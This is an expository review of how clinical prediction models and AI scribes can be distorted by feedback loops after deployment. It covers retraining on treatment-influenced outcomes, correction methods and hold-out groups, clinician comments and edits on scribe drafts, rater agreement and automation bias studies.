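Liley and colleagues assume that patients with high scores get more treatment. If they get less, a model's wrong predictions can lead to outcomes that seem to confirm them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital reserves ECMO for patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient does not receive it and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts 0%. If ECMO has improved in the meantime, nobody finds out because no transplant patients receive it.

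Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a model that learns from care it influenced. They used 31,269 intensive-care stays of more than 48 hours, with a death rate of about 10%, from MIMIC-IV, a Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center database. When the model predicted death for a patient who had survived, the simulation changed the recorded outcome to death with a probability equal to the doctors' trust in the model. This represented a doctor who believes the prediction and gives comfort care instead of treatment. When the model wrongly predicted survival, the simulation left the record unchanged, on the reasoning that a patient who died despite treatment would still have died.

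The researchers tracked the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) and the false positive rate. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the event than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't. It depends only on how the model ranks patients. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the event whom the model flags, so it also depends on the alert threshold. In one experiment with logistic regression, a simple statistical model, AUC stayed steady over repeated updates while the false positive rate kept rising from an initial 20%.

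As a simplified example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will die whatever happens and 900 would survive with treatment. The model flags 180 of the 900, a false positive rate of 20%. If doctors trust it completely and all 180 die untreated, the records contain 280 deaths and 720 survivors, none of whom the model flagged. A team aiming for a 20% false positive rate will now lower the threshold until the model flags 144 of the 720. It then flags 324 of the 900 patients who would survive with treatment, or 36%. After another round, it flags 49%. The ranking of patients hasn't changed, so the AUC measured against the original outcomes hasn't changed either.

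Adam and colleagues could see the rise because they kept a test set whose outcomes the model had never affected. In a hospital's own recent records, the false alarms would appear as correct predictions. The researchers suggest looking for a sudden jump in the share of recorded deaths that the model had flagged. If the model in the calculation had flagged 60 of the original 100 deaths, that share would rise from 60% to 86% after the first round, which a hospital could easily mistake for an improvement.

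The problem sometimes showed up in AUC. In a year-by-year run with random forests, which combine many decision trees, the updated model ended with a lower AUC than a model trained on data up to 1997 and never updated. Without the feedback loop, the updated model did better than the old one.

The false positive rate also depended on how the model was updated. It rose fastest with online updating, where each update makes one small adjustment using only the latest batch of data. It rose much less when the developers refitted the model on all the data, including the original training set, because the older correct records outweighed some of the altered ones. Refitting on only the past year of data was among the worst methods, although earlier researchers had recommended it for adapting quickly to a new record system. A hospital therefore needs to know why performance has changed before it chooses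 how to update its model.

Lower trust in the model slowed the damage considerably. The researchers tried fixed levels of trust from 50% to 100%, and also let trust fall as the model's false positive rate rose. Varying trust this way helped with XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, but not with random forests. With random forests, resetting the threshold lowered the false positive rate on the original training data. The simulation used that rate to set the doctors' trust, so trust went up. The authors call their study a worst-case analysis, which is fair because every false alarm in the simulation leads to a death when trust is 100%.

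Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that AUC can even improve when a model does harm. In their example, a cancer centre that used to give everyone palliative radiotherapy starts to reserve it for patients with longer predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter survival but respond better to radiotherapy. The new rule withholds radiotherapy from these patients, whom it would help, so they die sooner and the model separates them from the other patients better than before. They also prove that, in a simple setting where doctors previously treated everyone or no one, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes, which would make it useless for treatment decisions.

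Care influenced by one model can also degrade a different model trained on the resulting data. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation using 130,000 critical-care admissions. After a single retraining, a death predictor lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of surviving patients it correctly leaves unflagged. A new death predictor trained after a kidney-injury model had been in use lost 8% to 15%. A vendor can therefore unknowingly train a model on data influenced by a competitor's product.

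### What a simulation has to assume

All these results depend on how often doctors act on a prediction and how well the treatment works. In the alert example, doctors treated 80% of flagged patients. If they treated only 40%, the recorded rate would be 32%, the alerts would stay on, and every later update would give the same prediction. The same software's predictions could therefore oscillate in one hospital and settle in another. Simulation can show that an update rule is dangerous under stated conditions, but finding out how many hospitals meet those conditions requires observation. After the alerts stop, doctors may also keep treating patients they have learned to recognise, which would make the swings smaller.

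Using real patient records from MIMIC-IV doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the changes in who died were simulated. The critical-care simulation study recommended that developers simulate their own updating strategy at each site. That seems sensible, provided the site first measures how its doctors respond.

One possible response is not to retrain the model, but this can reduce its performance. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* compared update schedules over six years of emergency visits and found an average AUC of 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. The gain was modest, and the problem described here did not affect it because the model's predictions in the simulation had no effect on who was admitted.

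Replacing an old score raises the same difficulty. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes a new version of SPARRA, a Scottish score for the risk of emergency admission. General practitioners could already see the previous version and may have acted on it, so the data used to evaluate the new version could reflect the old one's influence.

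### How much unaffected data is enough

Drafting systems raise a slightly different question, because the model's output can become the training label directly. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, study a dataset that grows each round by m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model. They track a bias, such as how often a model labels female doctors as nurses. Suppose that training never produces a model whose bias differs from that of its training data by more than δ, a property they call consistent calibration. Then, however many rounds follow, the model's bias differs from that of the original human labels by at most:

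((m + k) / m) · δ

If people label 20% of the new examples and δ is one percentage point, the bias can grow by at most five points. If they label 1%, the limit is 100 points, which offers no protection.

The condition is hard to meet because inputs must keep coming from the same distribution and, each round, people must supply fresh labels that the model hasn't influenced. An edited draft doesn't qualify, because the clinician started from the model's text. If all of a vendor's signed notes began as drafts, m would strictly be zero. The inputs also change, because each note becomes part of the chart the system uses to draft later notes.

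Taori and Hashimoto tested their ideas on images and general text, not clinical records. They found that models were more stable when their outputs reproduced the variety in the training data. If two thirds of otherwise indistinguishable images show nurses, a model that always picks the more likely label will label them all as nurses, whereas one that picks labels at random in the same proportions as the training data will keep the original mix. This approach is awkward in medicine because no one wants a system to choose between two diagnoses at random.

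### Recording treatments and correcting for them

Mount Sinai's press release about the critical-care simulation, *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, quotes the lead researcher's advice that health systems should track which people machine learning predictions have affected. With that record and a good estimate of the treatment's effect, analysts can calculate what the risk would have been without treatment. In the alert example, they would divide the recorded 24% by 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 to get the untreated risk of 40%.

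Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, use a more general version to monitor a model in use. Let q₀ and q₁ be the shares of patients treated before and after deployment, and let E₀ and E₁ be the average effects of treatment on the risk of those treated. The model's own effect on the event rate is:

E₁ · q₁ − E₀ · q₀

In the example, this is −20 points × 0.8 − 0, or −16 points, and subtracting it from 24% gives 40% again. In the simulations, the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, which was enough to cause a relative error of about 40% in the observed sensitivity (the share of events the model flags). The corrected figures stayed close to the true ones.

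The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. If analysts in the example believed that treatment cut the risk by a quarter, they would calculate an untreated risk of 30%, and the alert would stop. Analysts can easily underestimate the effect, because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first, which makes the treatment look weaker than it is. Nobody can verify from the records alone that the analysis has allowed for every such difference between treated and untreated patients. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction per patient or visit, and it assumes that the model influences care only through its alerts. The paper is a preprint. It uses a published model based on hospital records to show the size of the distortion, but the extra treatments are simulated.

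Ansari and colleagues warn that adding treatment to the model as another predictor often makes matters worse, because treated patients were sicker to begin with and the model learns to associate treatment with higher risk. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) tests another shortcut, giving the new model the old model's prediction as an input. This greatly improved accuracy on simulated outcomes built from a breast cancer dataset. The paper cautions that a model used to maximise accuracy may still lead to too much or too little care, since it can be accurate by bringing about outcomes that are easy to predict.

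### Patients without the score

A hospital can avoid estimating the effect of treatment by not calculating scores for a random group of patients. Doctors treat these patients as they would have without the system, and developers train the next model on their records. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply this method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. They stress that the hospital must create this group deliberately. Patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace it, partly because most of them probably had low scores.

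Holding patients out harms some of them. If the hospital in the alert example holds out 100 of its 1,000 patients each year, it should expect 40 complications among them instead of 24. Those 16 extra complications are far fewer than the average of 80 caused by retraining on everyone. But 100 patients give only a rough estimate, with a margin of about ten percentage points either way, and a real model covers many kinds of patient.

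Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, with a suitably chosen hold-out group, the total cost grows no faster than N^(2/3), where N is the population size. If the population is eight times larger, the bound on the total cost is four times higher, so the bound per patient halves. The proof assumes that a model's error falls in proportion to the number of training patients and that the true risks drift gradually. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also argue that refusing to hold anyone out can be the less ethical choice, because everyone then receives a less accurate score. Ansari and colleagues raise the counterargument that once a tool becomes standard care, withholding it may put patients at risk. This objection is hardest to answer where the score triggers an urgent treatment and easiest where the score's benefit is still in doubt.

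The closest test on hospital data withheld the intervention instead of the score. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) used a trial at Michigan Medicine that randomly assigned 1,518 discharged patients to receive a follow-up phone call or not. The hospital wanted to know whether a readmission model from Epic, a large supplier of health records, predicted better than LACE, the index it already used. Using only the patients who got no call would give an unbiased comparison but discard the other patients' data. The researchers therefore estimated each called patient's risk without the call, and reweighted that group to resemble those who got no call.

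The study's method needed about 200 patients for an 80% chance of detecting Epic's advantage, whereas using only the uncalled patients required a trial of more than 1,000. A hospital could therefore learn more from a small randomised group than the simple approach suggests. The university's review board treated the trial as quality improvement and waived consent, so random withholding is at least sometimes acceptable. However, the study compared two existing models without retraining either, so it doesn't show that a model retrained this way would stay accurate through several updates.

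### Labels from independent review

For some systems, people who haven't seen the model's output can supply the labels. A second endoscopist can watch the original video and decide whether there was a polyp, whatever the system marked. A clinician can write a note from the audio without seeing the draft. Taori and Hashimoto's m is the number of labels like these. Such labels take expert time to produce, and a reviewer who glimpses the model's answer may follow it.

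Expert review can't determine whether treatment prevented an event. For example, an expert reading the chart of a patient who received early antibiotics can't be sure whether sepsis would have developed without them. This remedy therefore suits image readers and drafting systems much better than risk predictors.

Carefully checked labels don't always produce a better model. *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records*, a 2025 hospital study on predicting diabetes in pregnancy, compared a model trained on diagnoses taken directly from the records with one trained on diagnoses the researchers had validated. Both reached an AUC of 0.817 when tested against the validated diagnoses. The label errors came from record-keeping, not from a model's influence, so the result provides little evidence about labels that all lean toward an earlier prediction. It suggests that a hospital should compare labels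 on a small sample before paying experts to review thousands of charts.

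## What feedback channels in use have recorded

Hospitals have published very little of the feedback they collect. Most published feedback concerns AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the note. University of Edinburgh researchers who searched three databases for work on how clinics adopt scribes found only 27 articles, 13 of them empirical, according to a September report in Medical Economics (2026). The fullest accounts of clinicians' feedback come from three University of California health systems, so other hospitals may well see different patterns.

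### Comments from 55 of 470 physicians

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied comments that physicians typed into Abridge's scribe app between June 2024 and October 2025. The 470 physicians worked in outpatient clinics and had chosen to use the scribe. They used it in 50,123 encounters and commented on 467 of them, or 0.93%. All the comments came from 55 physicians, one of whom sent 151, about a third of the total.

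The researchers used Sentence-BERT, a language model, to convert each comment into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for comments with similar meanings. They then used BERTopic to group comments with similar numbers. The first run left 148 comments ungrouped, some of which clearly described safety problems. The researchers read the groups and removed 77 comments unrelated to safety, including praise for getting the "s" right in restless legs syndrome and fragments such as "Hi". Grouping the remaining 390 comments again separated the types of error more clearly.

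Medication errors were the largest group, with 72 of the 390 "safety-related" comments (18.5%). Physicians reported misspelled drug names, wrong doses and tapering instructions that were too vague. Another 15.1% concerned long discussions, such as those about the risks of surgery, that the scribe recorded badly, and 9.5% concerned confusion over who had said what or which patient had which history. "Safety-related" was a loose label, because 8.7% of the comments were mainly about formatting and organisation and 15.6% about wording and how the note referred to patients. A stricter filter would have raised the medication share.

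The researchers treat the comments as signs that problems exist and make no claim about how common those problems are, so none of these percentages is an error rate.

A rare error can still be dangerous. Workshop slides published with Lee's *AI in Clinical Practice* include a case from Jinoos Yazdany, a co-author of the scribe study who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). A patient was to stop taking tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, because of serious side effects, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." Yazdany's team is building language models to pick out critical safety events from the comments.

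The second-largest group, with 67 comments, concerned sleep medicine, including missing phone numbers for sleep centres. It appears to reflect one specialist who commented often. The researchers tried limiting each physician to ten comments, keeping the ten closest in meaning to that physician's average comment. The limit affected only five physicians, but the group sizes they report total 390 comments before it and 101 after, so those five must have written about 340 of the 390.

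The sleep group still had 13 comments after the limit, as expected, since someone who writes mostly about sleep will still do so in ten comments. But one physician could have written at most ten of the 13, so at least one other must have contributed. Medication errors made up 21 of the 101 comments, slightly more than their original share, so that finding doesn't seem to depend on the most prolific commenters.

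Automatic summaries can hide this kind of concentration. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the comments together, its summary attributed frustration about missing phone numbers to "many providers". The prompt described the input only as a list of short feedback notes, so the model probably had no way to distinguish thirty complaints by one physician from single complaints by thirty physicians.

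More clinicians respond when asked directly. The same researchers analysed 428 free-text responses from 279 physicians to a survey of scribe users, most of whom used other vendors' products. Some said the notes needed minimal editing, and others described extensive editing as a burden. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot at UC Davis in which 31 physicians rated 356 of 7,545 notes, or 4.7%. The rating form covered wrongly included material, omissions, invented content and bias, and how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. That response rate is about five times the rate of comments in the Abridge app.

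### What clinicians change in drafts

Edits are much more plentiful than comments. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties at the University of California, Irvine. A program compared the drafts with the final versions word by word and found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements. The researchers combined these into 713 edit units, each containing the sentences needed to understand a change. Eight coders labelled the units by subject, and a unit could have more than one label.

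| Subject of the edit | Share of the 713 edit units |
|---|---|
| Procedures, tests and laboratory orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social context | 17.8% |
| Names, pronouns and other personal details | 8.8% |
| Lay or technical wording | 7.2% |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |
| Empathy and politeness | 3.1% |

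Many of these edits could affect care. In one, a clinician changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 mg. The researchers had no recordings of the visits and did not check the drafts or the edits for correctness, so the edits in the table do not necessarily correct mistakes by the scribe.

The labels are also uncertain. The coders' average Cohen's kappa was 0.568, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers sampled only notes with edits, so the table doesn't show how often clinicians leave a draft unchanged.

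### Why they change it

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at Irvine in January and February 2026, showing them examples of such edits and asking what would lead someone to make them. Seventeen mentioned correcting errors to keep the record accurate. More mentioned adding detail that their specialty needs (25), meeting billing, coding or legal requirements (25), and making the note more professional or readable (26). These figures count clinicians who mentioned a reason, so they don't show what share of edits each reason explains.

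Some of the errors were serious. One draft recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's own. Another included a discussion of a different patient's chemotherapy orders, because a nurse had come into the room to talk about them.

Clinicians made other edits for insurance, billing or legal reasons that had little to do with whether the draft was right. A neurosurgeon made sure notes mentioned a certain number of weeks of physical therapy, because insurers might otherwise refuse to approve an operation. Oncologists listed every detail of a consent discussion so the hospital could bill for it. A clinician who would once have written "it's not lupus" now writes "low suspicion for lupus", as legal protection in case the diagnosis is wrong.

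That last habit makes it hard to interpret edits that change how certain a note sounds. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced part of a draft, they added hedging words more often than they removed them. Several of the Irvine clinicians complained that the scribe turned "possibly" into a definite statement, and restoring the hedge in those cases corrects an error. In other cases the doctor may have spoken plainly to the patient and become more cautious in writing. Only the recording would show which happened, because the draft and the final note look the same in both cases.

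Editing can also make a note worse. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched 66,297 pairs of draft and final note sections at Irvine for 251 terms that may stigmatise patients. At least one term appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final sections. Editing added such terms to 4,074 sections that had none, and removed all of them from 2,371.

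The word list is crude. Its most frequent match in the drafts was "control", which is harmless in a phrase like "blood pressure control", and the term clinicians added most often was "states", as in "the patient states". The more plainly judgemental terms are better evidence, though rarer. Clinicians added "refused" 109 times and removed it 12 times, and added "reluctant" 134 times and removed it 35 times. A scribe trained on these edits would presumably learn to use these terms more often.

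A high edit rate doesn't necessarily mean a high error rate. Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of the notes in their dataset of 30,000 encounters contain at least one ungrounded edit, which is a serious problem for training. For monitoring, the main problem is that error corrections are mixed with edits made for billing, legal caution and personal style. To count errors, a hospital could ask clinicians to mark the edits that correct a false statement, though many would probably skip the extra click.

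### Overrides

Alert overrides have an advantage over comments because the hospital knows how many times each alert appeared and can calculate what share clinicians rejected. The reason for a rise in that share is harder to establish, because clinicians may override an alert more often when it has become less accurate or when they have grown tired of it.

Free-text reasons can help to distinguish a faulty rule from a badly timed reminder. If twenty doctors dismiss a cervical screening reminder and each types that the patient has had a hysterectomy, the rule is probably failing to read the surgical history, which an engineer can check in an afternoon. If they all type "not now", the rule may be working correctly but firing at a bad moment. A menu offering only "not applicable" and "will do later" would probably separate these two cases, but it wouldn't point the engineer to the surgical history.

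### Why silence is not approval

The 415 physicians who sent no comments may have been satisfied, but there are at least three other explanations.

Dai and colleagues warn that clinicians may correct errors without reporting them, and the Irvine edits suggest that clinicians correct a great deal. A busy doctor might only fix the note, because changing "continue" to "stop" takes a few seconds and protects the patient, while writing to the vendor takes longer and does nothing for that patient.

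The clinician may also miss the error. A June commentary on the UC Davis pilot in Medical Economics (2026) reports that 94.7% of notes had no serious errors and that clinicians signed nearly 15% of notes without any edits. Many of those notes may have needed no edits, but the commentary warns of automation bias, since people are tempted to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right.

Omissions are especially easy to miss because nothing on the screen looks wrong. Lee, an emergency physician, describes a doctor who signs a note in five seconds between patients without noticing that a symptom is missing. He also points out that a later AI summary may treat an uncorrected error in an old note as confirmed history. By then, the clinician who could have recognised the error may no longer be involved.

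Finally, a clinician may have stopped using all or part of the tool. Yazdany notes in her slides that she doesn't use the scribe's assessment and plan at all, because writing that section is part of how she thinks through a case. Some clinicians interviewed at Irvine used the scribe only for sections they considered reliable. A hospital may receive fewer complaints about assessments and plans because the dissatisfied doctors now write their own.

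Studies of edits tend to leave out the drafts that clinicians rejected completely. Zhou and colleagues started with 98,331 pairs of drafts and final sections and excluded 32,034, about a third, because the final section was empty. Some of those may reflect data extraction problems, but others may be drafts that a clinician discarded. The Irvine interviews have a similar gap. Most participants came from a list of clinicians with more than 50 scribe-assisted encounters, so anyone who tried the scribe a few times and gave up was unlikely to be invited.

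### When complaints fall

Suppose a scribe produces 10,000 notes and 500 of them (5%) contain a serious error, which is close to the rate in the UC Davis pilot. If clinicians comment on 4% of the notes with serious errors and 0.5% of the rest, the hospital receives about 68 comments, and 20 of them (30%) concern serious errors.

The vendor then releases an update, and the share falls to 17%. The update may have halved the number of serious errors, or clinicians may have become half as willing to report them.

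| | Before | Serious errors halved | Reporting of them halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with a serious error | 500 | 250 | 500 |
| Comments on those notes | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Comments on other notes | 48 | 49 | 48 |
| Share of comments about serious errors | 30% | 17% | 17% |

The last two columns differ by about one comment in 58, so the hospital can't tell from the comments whether its patients are safer. More comments of the same kind wouldn't help, because both explanations predict the same share however many notes there are. A change in reporting could also make the scribe appear to have become worse. If the hospital ran a campaign that doubled reporting of serious errors, their share of comments would rise to 46%.

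Clinicians might report less over time because the novelty has worn off or because nobody acted on their earlier comments. Dai and colleagues found no strong sign that physicians commented mainly in either their first or their last encounters with the scribe. That is mild evidence against a simple decline in enthusiasm, but it comes from only 55 people.

Edits are ambiguous in the same way. Yazdany's slides cite conference work by Garcia-Agundez and colleagues on whether clinicians' editing of patient histories and plans changes over time. If editing declines at a hospital, the drafts may have improved or clinicians may be reading them less carefully. To find out which, someone other than the clinicians who signed the drafts has to count the errors in a sample of them.

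### Getting past selective reporting

One remedy is for the app, rather than clinicians, to select which notes get feedback. It could pick a small random share of encounters and display a specific question, such as whether the medication list is correct. Dai and colleagues also suggest guiding feedback towards safety, since many of the comments they collected were unrelated to it. The UC Davis form, which has questions about the type of error and its possible harm, would be a reasonable starting point.

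Prompts don't help with errors that clinicians fail to notice. Of 1,000 random notes in the example, about 50 would contain a serious error. If clinicians notice 60% of these errors, they would report about 30, even if everyone answered every prompt honestly. Some would ignore the prompts, and the hospital would need to check whether they differ from those who answer. A prompt may also make clinicians read more carefully, which is good for the patient but means that the prompted notes no longer show how carefully they normally read.

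Audits of cases that drew no complaint measure missed errors more directly. In the example, 480 of the 500 serious errors are in notes without a comment. Suppose independent reviewers check 1,000 of those notes, chosen at random, against recordings of the visits and catch every serious error. They should find about 48, which gives an estimate of 480 for all the uncommented notes, with a margin of about 130 either way. After the update, the same audit should find about 24 if the errors halved, for an estimate of 240 with a margin of about 95, or about 49 if only the reporting fell. An audit of this size can therefore show whether the errors fell or only the reporting did, which the comments could not, although checking 1,000 notes takes a lot of work.

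*Beyond Time Saved* proposes a cheaper version that clinicians can do themselves. For about one encounter in 20, the clinician writes or dictates a brief note before looking at the scribe's draft, and then compares the two. Because the draft can't influence the clinician's note, the comparison can reveal omissions that routine review misses, such as the patient's own explanation of the illness. It would be better to let a computer choose the encounters, since a tired clinician will be tempted to pick short ones. The method won't catch everything, because it depends on the clinician's memory of the visit.

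The same paper recommends checking particular kinds of encounter, such as first consultations, conversations involving family members, and visits where a patient learns of a serious diagnosis. Reviewers will probably find more errors per hour this way than in a random sample. They can't estimate an overall error rate from the results, though, because they chose the visits where they expected trouble. Its third suggestion is to add a few questions to existing patient surveys, since patients are well placed to notice some errors that a doctor might miss, such as a mention of a transplant they never had.

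Limiting each user's weight addresses a different problem, which is that a few people send most of the comments. A cap of ten comments per physician, as in the UCSF analysis, is simple to apply. I would rather count how many physicians report each problem, because this uses every comment without giving prolific commenters extra influence. Neither approach should be used to decide which reports to read. The sleep specialist may have been right about every missing detail, and one of the few people able to notice them. A report of a dangerous dose deserves attention whether it is a physician's first comment or the 151st.

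In 2025 Jessica Dai and three co-authors proposed "aggregated individual reporting", which uses reports from individual users to evaluate a system after deployment. The scribe study applies that idea and gives good reason to use comments to discover new kinds of error. A hospital that had not thought to test whether its scribe recorded tapering instructions would learn from the comments that it should. Dai and colleagues recommend judging how common a problem is by collecting more evidence on the problems clinicians raise and allowing for differences in how readily they comment. A few reports about tapering could, for example, prompt an audit of 200 randomly chosen notes in which a doctor changed a dose.

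Audits of scribe notes leave out visits where the clinician no longer uses the scribe. A hospital can search its usage logs for clinicians who have stopped recording visits or who regularly discard one section of the draft. A few phone calls to ask them why might reveal faults that none of the remaining users would think to report.

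## Experiments on the reliability of clinicians' judgements

Even if every clinician answered every prompt, a hospital would still have to decide how much to trust the answers. Two clinicians may disagree about the same case, and one clinician may judge the same case differently on two occasions. A whole group may also make the same mistake, for instance because they all saw the same wrong output first. Shared mistakes are the hardest to detect because the clinicians' answers agree with one another.

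### Measuring disagreement

Suppose two clinicians each accept 80% of a system's outputs, and they give the same verdict on 80% of cases. If each had clicked at random in those proportions, both would have accepted 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the outputs and both would have rejected 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would have agreed on 68% by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. It is low because the clinicians often disagree about which outputs to reject. They agree on accepting 70% of the outputs and on rejecting 10%, so when one rejects an output, the other accepts it half the time.

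Similar percentages of agreement can give very different kappas. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians rated the potential harm of 114 proposed medical steps, using five categories from none to death. They agreed on 78.1% of the steps, slightly less than the pair in the example, but their kappa was 0.716 because, with five categories in use, chance agreement was only about 23%.

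Kappas are lower for many medical judgements. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies that found kappas of 0.34 for pathologists diagnosing proliferative breast lesions, 0.28 for psychiatrists diagnosing major depression and 0.38 for experts reading brain-wave recordings. The first two are Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters.

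### Eleven consultants, eleven models

Sylolypavan and colleagues tested how disagreement among clinicians affects a model. Eleven intensive-care consultants in Glasgow graded the same 60 snapshots of patient data on a scale from A (stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Each snapshot included the heart rate, blood pressure, two oxygen measurements and the doses of two drugs. The researchers trained a separate random forest on each consultant's grades, then ran all eleven models on 2,600 cases from HiRID, an external intensive-care dataset.

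The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, and individual pairs ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. A patient's grade therefore depended heavily on whose labels were used to train the model. Fleiss' kappa was 0.174 for patients who were about to leave intensive care alive and 0.267 for patients who were about to die.

The models also performed badly. The researchers counted a model as correct if it gave an A in the last hour before discharge or an E in the last hour before death. The first consultant's model was correct for 337 of 1,300 discharges and 229 of 1,300 deaths. This standard was harsh, since a patient can reasonably leave intensive care with a B. One consultant had given an E to only one of the 60 snapshots, so that consultant's model had almost no data from which to learn about the sickest patients.

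Sixty examples would be too few to build a clinical model today, so these accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest. The comparison of ways to combine labels is more useful. A model trained on the majority vote of all eleven consultants classified 25% of the outside cases correctly, compared with 44% when the vote included only consultants whose grades were "learnable", meaning that a model could reproduce them well.

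Learnability is a reasonable test of whether someone applies a consistent rule, but the rule may be wrong. For example, a consultant who graded every patient B would be perfectly learnable. Learnability also did not reliably predict how well a consultant's model would do elsewhere. The correlation between the two was 0.51 on the snapshots, but −0.51 under one way of scoring a five-hour series of readings. Low learnability is therefore a good reason to talk to a rater, but only weak grounds for discarding their labels.

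Training may reduce disagreement. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, agreement about images of wounds was higher among raters with more relevant training and a good amount of self-confidence. The study compared different people, so it doesn't show that a course would increase agreement among the others.

### The same clinician on two occasions

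Some disagreement between clinicians comes from each clinician's own inconsistency. Suppose two doctors apply the same standard to a yes-or-no question, but each slips on a random 10% of cases. They will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. Each doctor would also match her own earlier answers 82% of the time if she saw the same cases again. A hospital that measured only agreement between doctors might conclude that the two had different standards.

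Researchers can repeat some cases to tell whether doctors disagree because their views differ or because each doctor judges inconsistently. If two doctors each gave the same answer on 98% of repeated cases but agreed with each other on 82%, their disagreement would reflect a real difference in views. Sylolypavan and colleagues did not repeat any cases, but they recommend doing so in future work.

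In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnosed 100 images twice, three months apart, and saw an AI prediction only the second time. In 33 cases, a reader who had diagnosed an image correctly the first time got it wrong the second time, even though the AI prediction was correct. Bad advice can't explain these errors, but haste might, because the readers took a median of three seconds per image. The study had no second reading without AI, so it can't show how many of the other changes, including the improvements, would have happened anyway.

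### Correct and incorrect advice

Experiments on automation bias give clinicians some wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents read 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with a right or wrong AI estimate of the cancer risk. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggested classifications. The table gives the share of correct answers.

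| Experiment | Readers | Advice correct | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, management decisions | Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| | Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammogram ratings | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but only the advanced residents were almost unaffected. One likely reason is that they read descriptions of the findings and could check the estimate against the text, whereas Dratsch's radiologists had to interpret images. Dratsch and colleagues also built up trust by making the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, far more than Sánchez would expect of a system in clinical use. The residents' experiment was small, with ten people in each group, and ChatGPT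 wrote the cases. Its most worrying result was that when the AI estimate was wrong, early-stage residents chose the right management for 48% of malignant cases, down from 92%.

Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half of them received ChatGPT-4o recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six cases. They could ignore the recommendations, but their reasoning scores were 14 percentage points lower than the other group's after adjustment. If the whole loss fell on the three flawed cases, it averaged about 28 points per flawed case. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the effect.

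The harm from automation bias also depends on how often the system is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI output was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 observations (0.2%) met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. However, those 12 were a tenth of the cases in which the AI was wrong, and that proportion matters more to developers who rely on clinicians to find errors.

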